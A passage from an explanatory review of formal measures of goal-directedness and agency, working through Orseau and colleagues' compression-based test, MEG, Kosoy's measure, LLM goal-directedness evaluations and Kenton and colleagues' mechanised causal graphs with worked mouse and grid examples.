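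The agent mixture adds up the goals in the same way as the device mixture adds up rules, $M_g = \sum_u w_u \pi_u$. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior weight, so the weights cancel in Bayes' rule. Writing $L_d$ and $L_g$ for the two lengths in bits, $-\log_2 M_d$ and $-\log_2 M_g$,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,L_g - L_d}}.$$

If the agent account is one bit shorter than the device account, the odds are two to one that the system is an agent. If it is ten bits shorter, the odds are about a thousand to one.

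The accounting favours agents in one respect. The observer uses a map of the environment to find the best outputs, but neither the map nor the planning adds to $L_g$, whereas the length of a device account includes every response it uses. Orseau and colleagues notice a related problem. If the prior also penalises devices for long computations, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of the utility function twice. The factor of two is a judgement about the size of the correction and isn't required by the theory.

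### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenter chooses the path of a yellow triangle, which moves one cell at a time. The agent mixture contains four equally weighted goals, one for reaching each balloon.

The devices know only what kind of cell is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. The cell can be a wall, empty or one of the four colours, which makes 24 combinations, or *contexts*. With four possible responses to each, there are $4^{24}$ deterministic rules, about 280 trillion. The experiment does not measure their lengths as programs. It gives each context its own unknown probabilities for the four moves and averages over them:

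$$M_d = \prod_c \frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!},$$

where $T_c$ counts how often context $c$ came up and $T_{c,i}$ counts how often the triangle then made move $i$.

The formula is easier to follow one move at a time. If a context has come up $n$ times and the triangle made a certain move on $m$ of them, the probability of that move next time is $(m+1)/(n+4)$. The first move in a new context therefore takes two bits to encode. If the triangle makes the same move every time that context comes up, the second move takes 1.3 bits, the third 1.0, and the eleventh only 0.35. Contexts that never come up add no bits. A device account is short when a few contexts recur often and the triangle always responds to each in the same way.

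The paper reports lengths as negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The last column below gives the differences in bits.

| Path | Device | Agent | Shorter account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, by 28.1 bits |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, by 9.9 bits |
| Poor route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, by 16.6 bits |
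| Turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, by 36.7 bits |
| Changed goal, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, by 49.3 bits |
| Changed goal, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, by 39.9 bits |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, by 3.6 bits |

For the direct route, the difference is $18.16 - 11.31 = 6.85$, so the odds are about 940 to one ($e^{6.85}$) in favour of an agent. An observer who initially gave agents a one-in-a-thousand chance would end up close to even odds.

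The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as the route of an agent, by a larger margin than the direct route does. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and the triangle made enough good moves to outweigh its mistakes.

The odds don't show whether either account is any good. To check that, we can compare both accounts with a list of the triangle's moves, which takes two bits per move. Listing the 25 moves in circles takes 50 bits. The device account takes 26 bits, but the agent account takes 54, so supposing that the triangle wants a balloon is worse than just listing the moves. Listing the 100 random moves takes 200 bits, and the accounts take 204 and 208, so neither account compresses them.

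The paper nevertheless gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device. This classification is correct, because a random source is a device in the sense used here, but the 92% mostly reflects which mixture can imitate coin tossing in fewer bits. The device mixture contains a rule that makes every move equally likely, and specifying that rule takes about four bits. The agent mixture's closest match is an agent that errs around 60% of the time.

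One of the numbers printed for the path that turns at walls must be wrong. The paper gives 17.24 as the negative log of the agent's posterior. When one account is this far ahead, that figure should be almost exactly the difference between the two lengths, which is $45.55 - 20.09 = 25.46$. The odds favour a device either way, by about 31 million to one if 17.24 is right and by more than 100 billion to one if the lengths are right. The mismatch is smaller for the circling path, where the paper prints 19.40 but the lengths give 19.47.

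### Changing goals

On one path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns back before reaching it and goes to the green one. (The first balloon is magenta in one part of the paper's text and apparently blue in another.) If an agent must keep one goal throughout, a large part of this path counts as mistakes, and the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one.

People often change their minds partway, so Orseau and colleagues also try a mixture in which the agent switches goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Encoding a switch at step 30 takes about five bits, and naming the new goal takes two more. For an agent that never switches, allowing switches adds at most $\log_2(T+1)$ bits over the whole path. The switching method does not combine well with the integral over error rates, so the calculation uses fifty fixed rates instead. With switching allowed, the odds become about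 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

The triangle made the same moves in both calculations, but changing the observer's idea of what an agent can do shifted the odds by almost 90 bits. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would not object to much of this, since they call their own probability subjective. But the enormous odds are conditional on the observer's list of goals and rules, and she cannot tell from them whether the list leaves out something important.

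The same calculation shows that an observer can be sure that something has a goal before she knows which one. Between steps 3 and 19, the triangle seemed to be heading for one of the balloons other than the magenta one, but she could not tell from the calculation which it was. She could be certain that the goal was the green balloon only after the triangle had turned back and entered the middle corridor.

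### What the paths can show

The experimenter drew these paths to look like typical agents and devices, and the method classifies them as intended. This is a useful check on the mathematics, but it gives no error rate because the method was not tested on a sample of systems whose nature was known independently. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the results with human judgements, but did not do so.

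The individual verdicts also depend on the choice of goals. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to describe the path that turns at walls as "it wants to avoid walls". Their agent mixture doesn't include that goal, so the agent length of 45.55 measures how badly the four balloons explain the path and leaves wall avoidance untested.

A later experiment used a longer list of goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study programs that stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. One program was trained to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When the coin is somewhere else, the program mostly ignores it and runs to the end. The paper defines this kind of failure as one where the reward is low but the agent mixture fits better on average than the device mixture.

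Another test of the definition used a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. The paths were again artificial, but a program generated them from random starting points. When the path led to the correct, fixed goal, the agent length was 5.7 and the device length 20.8, in the same units as before. When the goal had moved but the path still led to the old square, the agent length was 14.1 and the device length 30, so a system that reliably went to the wrong place still counted as an agent. Paths that wandered at random unless they happened to meet a memorised route had an agent length of 72 and a device length of 69, and a 7% probability of coming from an agent.

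These results distinguish having a goal from having the intended goal, which is useful to anyone who built a system for a purpose. Orseau ran this experiment too, so it is not an independent replication. Langosco and colleagues warn that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the scheme.

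### When there is little to compress

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to defining agents by compression. One concerns systems that can do very little. If a system makes a single choice between two options, any policy already has a very short description, so stating a goal can't shorten it much.

It might seem that the observer only has to watch for longer. We can test this by applying the formulas of Orseau and colleagues to a case that neither paper works out. Suppose a mouse comes to the same junction every morning, always sees the same thing, and turns left or right. On the device side there is one context with two possible moves. On the agent side there are two goals, reaching the left arm and reaching the right arm. If the mouse has turned right on $R$ of $T$ mornings, then

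$$M_d = \frac{R!\,(T-R)!}{(T+1)!} = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{R}^{-1}.$$

Under the goal of reaching the right arm, the sequence has $R$ best moves and $T-R$ mistakes, so the closed form gives it the same probability. The goal of reaching the left arm also gives it this probability, because the observer gave high error rates the same weight as low ones. The two mixtures are therefore equal whatever the mouse does, and the probability that it is an agent stays at one half even after a thousand mornings.

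Variety helps to distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose there is cheese in the left arm on half the mornings and in the right arm on the other half, and the mouse can see where it is and always goes to it. The possible goals are now to reach the cheese and to avoid it. After 100 mornings, the agent mixture gives the record a probability of 1/101. The device mixture needs a separate response for cheese on the left and cheese on the right, and gives the record a probability of $1/51^2$. The odds in favour of an agent are about 26 to one.

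If the mouse instead meets ten different junctions, ten times each, and always finds the cheese, the odds rise to $11^{10}/101$, or about 257 million to one. The record is the same length as before, but the devices have ten responses to learn and the agent still has only one goal. This result depends on what counts as a response. If the observer allows the rule "turn towards the cheese", a device also needs only one response, and the odds return to even.

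The objection by Kenton and colleagues holds for systems that repeatedly face the same simple choice, and no amount of observation helps there. It is weaker for systems that meet many situations in which the same goal requires different outputs.

### A rock that fits the pipe

The other objection is about accidents. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't there for that reason. Compression depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock might count as an agent.

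An actual rock isn't much of a problem for the method. Staying put is about the simplest rule there is, so an account based on a goal can hardly be shorter. In the formulas, a rock that can only stay or move is like the mouse at its unchanging junction. The probability stays at one half however long the rock is watched, as long as the pipe never changes.

A longer record does help if the conditions change. Suppose the pipe widens after 50 of 100 rounds, so that the rock would have to move to block it, but the rock stays where it is. The rule "stay put" still predicts every round. An agent account based on blocking the pipe needs 96 extra bits to specify which 50 rounds were mistakes.

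The objection is more troubling for complicated devices, though luck soon stops being a plausible explanation for why they fit a goal. If a device gives one of four responses in each of 20 contexts, a rule chosen at random has about one chance in a trillion of picking the best response every time. But a system can also fit a goal because it stores what somebody else worked out, as the table of the teacher's answers does. As long as the world stays as it was when that person filled in the table, no record of the outputs, however long, can distinguish the table from the teacher.

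Orseau and colleagues needn't regard this as a mistake, given what they say about the Go network. Kenton and colleagues would, because they define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They disagree partly about what the word "agent" is for. An observer who wants to predict the next output in familiar conditions can treat the table as a teacher without predicting any worse, but Shah's warning about new conditions applies too.

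### Later definitions based on length

Since 2018 other writers have used description length in ways that seem to conflict. *Goals and short descriptions*, an online essay, connects goals with short policies. Most lookup tables cannot be compressed, while a policy produced by reinforcement learning can be written compactly as a training algorithm plus a way of assigning rewards. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) holds instead that an entity whose behaviour fits a short formula is not an agent.

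Each of these proposals uses a single length, and each has trouble with easy cases. A system that always gives the same output has a very short policy but no obvious goal. A program that finds the shortest way out of any maze fits a short formula, but it clearly pursues a goal. Comparing two lengths avoids this problem by testing whether a description of the goal is much shorter than rules that would produce the same behavior.

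Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents, makes that comparison in a different way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* describes a problem close to the one that McGregor and colleagues raised: for any policy, there is a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. A utility function of this kind contains the whole policy, though, so it is no shorter. Kosoy's measure makes use of that fact. In simplified notation, a policy $\pi$ has the score

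$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,\zeta}\left[\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U) - B(\zeta)\right].$$

Here $U$ is a goal, $\zeta$ is a set of beliefs about the environment, $K$ is the length of the shortest program for its argument, and $B(\zeta)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the beliefs. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ that serve the goal at least as well as $\pi$, given those beliefs. A high score means that any program that does as well must be much longer than a statement of the goal and the beliefs.

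A thermostat scores close to zero, because the rule for switching the heating on is about as short as the goal of keeping the room warm. A contrived goal that restates the policy scores no higher. Orseau and colleagues' 2018 method calculates a probability from a record of outputs, whereas Kosoy's calculates a number of bits from a complete policy. A device in the 2018 method has to reproduce what the system did, while in Kosoy's it only has to achieve the goal as well as the system does, by any means.

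A Go program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly and need only a few lines beyond the rules. It would never finish in practice, but $K$ counts length and ignores time. The shortest program that plays as well as a strong network might therefore be very short, which would give the network a low score. A commenter on Kosoy's article made this point about optimisers in general. Kosoy agreed, and expects the version that ignores computing time to be only a toy model. A realistic version would count computation as well as length.

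A high score also does not determine the goal. Kosoy had conjectured, roughly, that it would. A reader asked what happens if someone changes the utility function only in situations the system never enters, and Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was false. For instance, if the teacher never sets a word problem on the first day, we cannot tell from its behavior how it would value the result of setting one.

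No one can compute $K$ exactly, and Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid it by drawing goals at random. They assign a random reward to every transition in a small artificial world, work out the best policy for those rewards, and ask how often the policy $\pi_0$ under study comes out. They divide this by the chance of getting the same policy by choosing every action at random:

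$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

The logarithm of $G$ is the difference between two description lengths. A world with ten states and four actions has $4^{10}$ policies, so specifying one takes 20 bits. If a policy is best for one random set of rewards in a thousand, specifying it through rewards takes about ten bits, or ten fewer. Xu and Rivera also try a version with rewards on only some transitions, as a stand-in for simple goals.

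They couldn't count all the reward functions, so they trained a classifier to tell which of the two sources a policy came from. If the classifier gives probability $p$ that the policy came from random rewards, then $G = p/(1-p)$. They tested this on 10,000 small worlds of that size, using policies that were either best for some rewards or random. The most informative clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies tended not to do.

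The definition is much easier to apply than Kosoy's, but it doesn't compare the agent account with simple device accounts. When actions are assumed to be random, every policy has the same description length, even one that follows a rule only a few bits long. The classifier will tend to rate a system that keeps moving because its wheels don't lock as more goal-directed than one that stops, which is the same problem as with the rock.

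## Measuring how goal-directed a process is

Two processes that are both probably agents may differ in how strongly they pursue their goals. For example, an observer might be sure that two mice are both after the cheese, though one finds it 80% of the time and the other always does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than uniform chance does.

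### From a goal to a prediction

A goal alone lets us predict only what a perfect agent would do. To cover imperfect agents, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, because any less random policy would build in assumptions beyond the goal and that level. They measure randomness by *entropy*, the average of $-\log p$ over the policy's choices, where $p$ is the probability of each choice.

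In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth $+1$ and missing it $-1$. A mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on, has an expected utility of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A mouse that always succeeds on the right and succeeds with probability 0.6 on the left has the same expected utility. The first mouse's policy has the higher entropy (0.50 against 0.34, using natural logarithms), so it represents that level of success.

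The score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^m}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^m(D \mid \text{what precedes } D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ runs over the decisions, $|D|$ is the number of options at each one, and $\pi^m$ ranges over the policies that are most random at each level of success. The first logarithm measures how well $\pi^m$ predicts the behaviour, and the second measures how well uniform guessing does.

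For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, some of the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate's chance of heading for the cheese | Expected utility | Average log probability of the mouse's moves | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best candidate succeeds as often as the mouse does, which gives the mouse a score of 0.19 nats. A candidate with a near-perfect success rate predicts worse than random guessing because it assigns very low probability to each of the mouse's misses. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

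With a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

$$\pi^m(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]},$$

where $s$ is what the mouse sees, $d$ is its move and $\beta$ is a *rationality parameter*. At $\beta = 0$ the policy guesses uniformly, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best option. For the 80% mouse, the best fit is $\beta = \log 2$. When there are many decisions, an algorithm works backwards from the last one to find the policy for a given $\beta$. It then raises $\beta$ if the observed process earns more than that policy and lowers it if the process earns less, until the two earn the same.

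### What the definition guarantees

Doubling a utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the score either. Two policies that are equally successful on the old scale are equally successful on the new one, so the set of most random policies is the same on both scales. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 would lose this property. A mouse that always got the cheese would then have an average log probability of $-0.13$ under the original utilities and $-0.018$ under the doubled ones, so changing the units would make it seem to want the cheese more.

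The score also has fixed limits:

$$0 \le \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) \le \sum_D \log |D|.$$

The score cannot fall below zero, because uniform guessing is always one of the candidates, and it cannot exceed its upper limit, because no log probability is above zero. A process that chooses uniformly at random scores zero for every goal, and one that follows the only optimal policy reaches the upper limit. This limit grows with the number of decisions and options, since a longer or harder problem allows more evidence. A raw score of 5 could therefore mean near-perfect pursuit of a goal over eight binary choices or a slight tendency toward it over a thousand.

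Finally, a process scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting the cheese, every policy is equally successful, and the most random one is to choose actions uniformly at random.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it. The measure also covers levels of success below chance, which correspond to negative values of $\beta$. A mouse that never gets the cheese when guessing would succeed half the time is unlikely to be failing by accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, to treat avoidance as negative goal-directedness, one can multiply the score by $-1$ when a process does worse than chance. The sign matters a good deal for a task generator, because without it a staircase that mistakenly sets harder work after every failure can score as high for helping the pupil as one that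 works correctly.

### Errors and easy goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The goal square gives a reward of 10, cliff squares give $-10$ and all others give $-1$.

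The first experiment used policies that take a random action at a fixed rate and the best action otherwise. The experimenters scored how goal-directed each policy was with respect to the actual reward, and then with respect to the best-fitting reward that a small neural network could find.

| Error rate | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
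| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the errors increase. The fall in the middle column is surprisingly steep, given that an optimal policy for the one-square goal scores 37.8. A likely reason is that the candidate policies rarely make costly mistakes, whereas the tested policies are as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends both on how often a process errs and on whether its errors follow the pattern assumed in the definition.

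In the second experiment, the policies were optimal, but the goal became easier as it grew from one square to four along the top row and the last column.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A policy's success is weaker evidence that it is pursuing the goal when many other policies also do well. The score for the actual reward therefore falls overall, though it rises slightly from three goal squares to four. The score for the best reward found stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, which strongly suggests a narrower goal. With one goal square, this score is slightly below the score for the actual reward. That could not happen if the search were perfect and the network could represent the actual reward, but MacDermott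 and colleagues warn that the search guarantees only a lower bound.

The same would apply to a goal such as "the pupil gets some practice at arithmetic". Almost any sequence of sums achieves this goal, so achieving it gives little reason to attribute it to the program.

### Chance is a weak opponent

MEG compares a goal only with uniform guessing, not with the best device description. A mouse whose legs make it always turn right gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of reaching the right-hand arm. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which includes device rules, would leave the probability that this mouse is an agent at one half, as it did for the mouse at the unchanging junction.

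None of these papers scores a task generator, but we can score the staircase in a simple case. Suppose it is at a middle level and can go up or down. After a pass, a harder task suits the pupil with probability 0.7 and an easier one with probability 0.3, and after a failure these probabilities are reversed. The staircase always makes the better choice, so its score for the goal of setting suitable tasks is 0.69 nats, or one bit, per round, the highest possible. Over twenty rounds scored separately, the goal predicts the choices better than coin tossing does by twenty bits, or about a million to one. The calculation doesn't compare the goal with the rule "up after a pass, down after a failure", which predicts all twenty choices equally well.

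A teacher that always sets the more suitable task has the same score as the staircase, but their scores can differ for a more distant goal, such as the pupil's final skill. If the staircase's move is the better one for that goal in only 80% of rounds, with equal stakes in each, it scores 0.19 per round, like the mouse, while a perfect teacher still scores 0.69. We can therefore use MEG to compare goals for the same process, but not to decide whether we need a goal at all.

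Even a sampler can score above zero if its fixed distribution is uneven. One that sets carrying half the time and each of the other four levels an eighth of the time scores 0.22 for the goal of having the pupil practise carrying. This is higher than the 80% mouse's score, even though the sampler's choices don't depend on the pupil.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives two more examples of goals that are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to want 20°, and a rock can be said to want to roll downhill. MEG correctly gives the rock a score of 0, because the maximum score for something with only one option is $\log 1 = 0$. But if the observer counts the other temperatures as options, the broken thermostat gets the maximum score for keeping the room at 20°.

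Replacing uniform guessing with the best device rule would not fix this, because the process's own policy is a device rule, and no prediction of its behaviour can be better on average than that policy. A goal could therefore match the best device rule but never beat it. It can beat device rules only if longer rules are penalised, which is why Orseau and colleagues need a prior over programs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid choosing such a prior, but their score then measures only how far behaviour departs from chance in the direction of a goal.

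### Absent cheese, black holes and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on awkward cases, including one where the mouse wanders around a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so they object that random wandering cannot be distinguished from pursuing the cheese, and that any agent would count as directed at anything it cannot influence. All these mice score zero under the proof about goals that a process cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so a score of zero does not show that a mouse has no interest in cheese.

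They are right about the grid, but MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence and accept that a process can be goal-directed without showing it. If there were cheese in the grid, a hungry mouse would soon behave differently from an indifferent one. Similarly, we can't tell whether a program has the goal of teaching addition by watching it with a pupil who has already mastered addition.

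In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the proof covers this case depends on how the observer models it, since the mouse's moves do affect its path. But the score follows from the definition without the proof. If every path ends with the same utility, every policy is equally successful, so uniform guessing is the only candidate and the score is zero.

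If the left-hand path is instead worth a millionth more than the right-hand one, a mouse that always goes left has the maximum score, because the definition does not depend on the scale of the utilities and $\beta$ can be as large as necessary. MEG therefore does not distinguish a goal that matters a great deal from a slight preference that only breaks a tie.

Another objection is that an observer can state the mouse's goal more or less specifically. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat now or keep the cheese for later. Under the definition, two goals get the same score if they give every move the same expected utility in every situation the mouse meets. To tell them apart, the observer has to find a situation in which the best move depends on the goal, for instance by swapping the cheese for another food.

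MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a process affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, its goal-directedness score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as for the later one, provided that the observer considers every utility function over each. For example, if a teacher's tasks affect a pupil's June test only through what the pupil can do at the end of May, a teacher who cares only about the test will look at least as strongly directed at the pupil's skill in May. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before June, but can't conclude that the teacher wants the skill for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

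Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection is about interaction. In their example, two mice in a grid can each see what the other decides. Since each decision depends on the other, the causal graph contains a loop, and the usual methods for calculating probabilities no longer apply. If the mice are competing, one may also bluff by moving away from the cheese, so the other has to reason about its rival's reasoning. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

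Part of this problem comes from how the example is set up. Two simultaneous moves cannot each respond to the other, and giving each round its own variables removes the loop. An observer can also score one mouse at a time by treating the other mouse's policy as part of the environment, but the score then applies only to a mouse facing that rival. The observer also needs to know how the rival would respond to moves the first mouse never made, because calculating MEG requires trying other policies in the environment. A pupil who fails on purpose to get easier sums creates the same difficulty for anyone scoring her tutor. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools, as long as users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

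### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, raise a different complaint, that earlier measures, MEG among them, mix up how hard a system tries with how able it is. Their own score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

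where $R$ is the total reward and "best" means the best that a system with these abilities could do. Random choice still gives zero, but doing worse than random now gives a negative score.

For the 80% mouse, this formula gives $0.6/1 = 0.6$ if the mouse could have found the cheese every time, and $0.6/0.6 = 1$ if its nose is right only 80% of the time and the mouse always follows it. MEG is 0.19 in both cases when the observer relates the mouse's moves to where the cheese is. If she relates them to what the mouse smells instead, a mouse that always follows its nose scores 0.69. MEG can therefore allow for a limitation if the observer knows about it and includes it in the model.

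In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on stacking blocks whose heights the models could measure only with random error. They first tested individual skills, such as estimating a height, then simulated how well each model would do if it used those skills fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but measured each one only once. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement. These results support separating effort from ability, although the method assumes that the models used their full ability on the smaller tests.

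Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate fully visible grids. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement must be luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good. The researchers also could not reliably change the model's behaviour with simple edits to its internal activity, so they have not shown that the map guides its moves. Still, a score based on the real grid would count all these moves as evidence against goal-directedness, even where the model was pursuing the goal with a poor map.

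The same study placed a useless key on one of two equally short routes. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Both routes serve the stated goal equally well, so under MEG for that goal they would be equally likely. An observer would find the preference only by also scoring the goal of collecting keys.

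## The causal test: does behaviour change when its consequences change?

A mouse that always turns right and a mouse that wants cheese behave identically as long as the cheese is on the right. Telling them apart requires moving the cheese. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by this kind of test, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their everyday example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, it would probably choose a different price. The rock in the pipe, by contrast, would stay where it was however wide the pipe became. Dennett held that reasons move an agent, and the definition turns this idea into a question about cause and effect.

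### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues work through a case with three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and turns left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand square. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

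A mouse that turns right can get the cheese by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or by sliding left when the cheese happens to be on the left. Its chance is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, compared with 0.30 if it turns left. For any values of $p$ and $q$,

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Turning right is therefore better when $p$ and $q$ are both above or both below one half, and turning left is better when one is above and the other below. If either is exactly one half, the two turns are equally good.

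### Two kinds of variable

An *object-level variable* is a quantity that takes a value in one episode, such as one morning on the ice. In the mouse example, these are the mouse's turn $D$, the square $X$ where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Each object-level variable has exactly one *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, that specifies how it depends on its causes. Here $\widetilde{D}$ is the mouse's rule for choosing a turn, $\widetilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice ($p$), and $\widetilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be ($q$).

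A *mechanised causal graph* contains both kinds of variable and an arrow, or *edge*, from each cause to its direct effects. In the mouse's graph, the turn affects the position and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, which gives the edges $D \to X \to U$. Each mechanism also has an edge to its own variable. The edges that matter for agency run between mechanisms, from $\widetilde{X}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ and from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$, opposite to the order of events. The mouse turns before it reaches the cheese on any one morning, but where the cheese tends to be affects how it turns.

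Causal models usually leave out edges between mechanisms, on the assumption that the mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent's decision rule breaks this assumption because it depends on how the rest of the world works.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before the players choose their policies, which they can take into account, from those made after their policies are fixed. It models the earlier interventions as changes to a mechanism and the later ones as changes to an object-level variable. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) adds the cases in between, where only some players know about an intervention.

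Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining the mouse experiment repeated over many mornings. To change a mechanism, the experimenter moves the cheese to the left on nearly every morning and waits until the mouse has finished learning. To change an object-level variable, she picks the mouse up on a single morning and puts it in the left-hand square. The mouse can learn only from earlier mornings, so it cannot respond to the second kind of change.

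The system must therefore be able to find out that the world has changed. An experimenter can simply tell a person. But a mouse that keeps turning right after the cheese has moved may not want cheese, or it may not have noticed the move, and the experimenter has to rule out the second explanation before accepting the first.

### Edges that mark a goal

An edge between two mechanisms shows that one responds to the other, but not why. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. To find out which of them the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenter needs to cut some of the causal links. She does this by changing a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its causes, and she lets the mouse learn about this change too.

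Consider an edge from the mechanism of a variable $W$ to the mechanism of a variable $V$. Kenton and colleagues call it a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

1. $V$'s mechanism still responds to $W$'s mechanism when $W$ no longer affects anything else.
2. $V$'s mechanism stops responding when $V$ no longer affects anything else.

The first condition tests whether $W$ matters for its own sake. If the mouse wanted to be in the right-hand square only because of the cheese, it would lose interest in the square once being there no longer affected whether it got cheese. The second condition tests whether $V$ adapts because of its effects. A weathervane turns with the wind, but it would still do so if nothing depended on which way it pointed.

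The second condition is slightly stricter than the first, because it requires the response to vanish under every way of cutting the links, while the first only requires the response to survive under one.

### From experiments to a graph

Kenton and colleagues turn these definitions into two algorithms. The first draws the mechanised causal graph:

1. Pick two variables and hold all the others fixed. Vary the first and see whether the second changes. If it does under any setting of the others, draw an edge from the first to the second. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
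2. Check that every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism and that no edges connect the wrong kinds of variable. If the check fails, stop and report an error.
3. For each edge between mechanisms, cut the links as the two conditions require, and mark the edge as terminal if it passes.

The second algorithm uses only the finished graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge goes into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge comes out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through a chain. If there are no terminal edges, there are no agents, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

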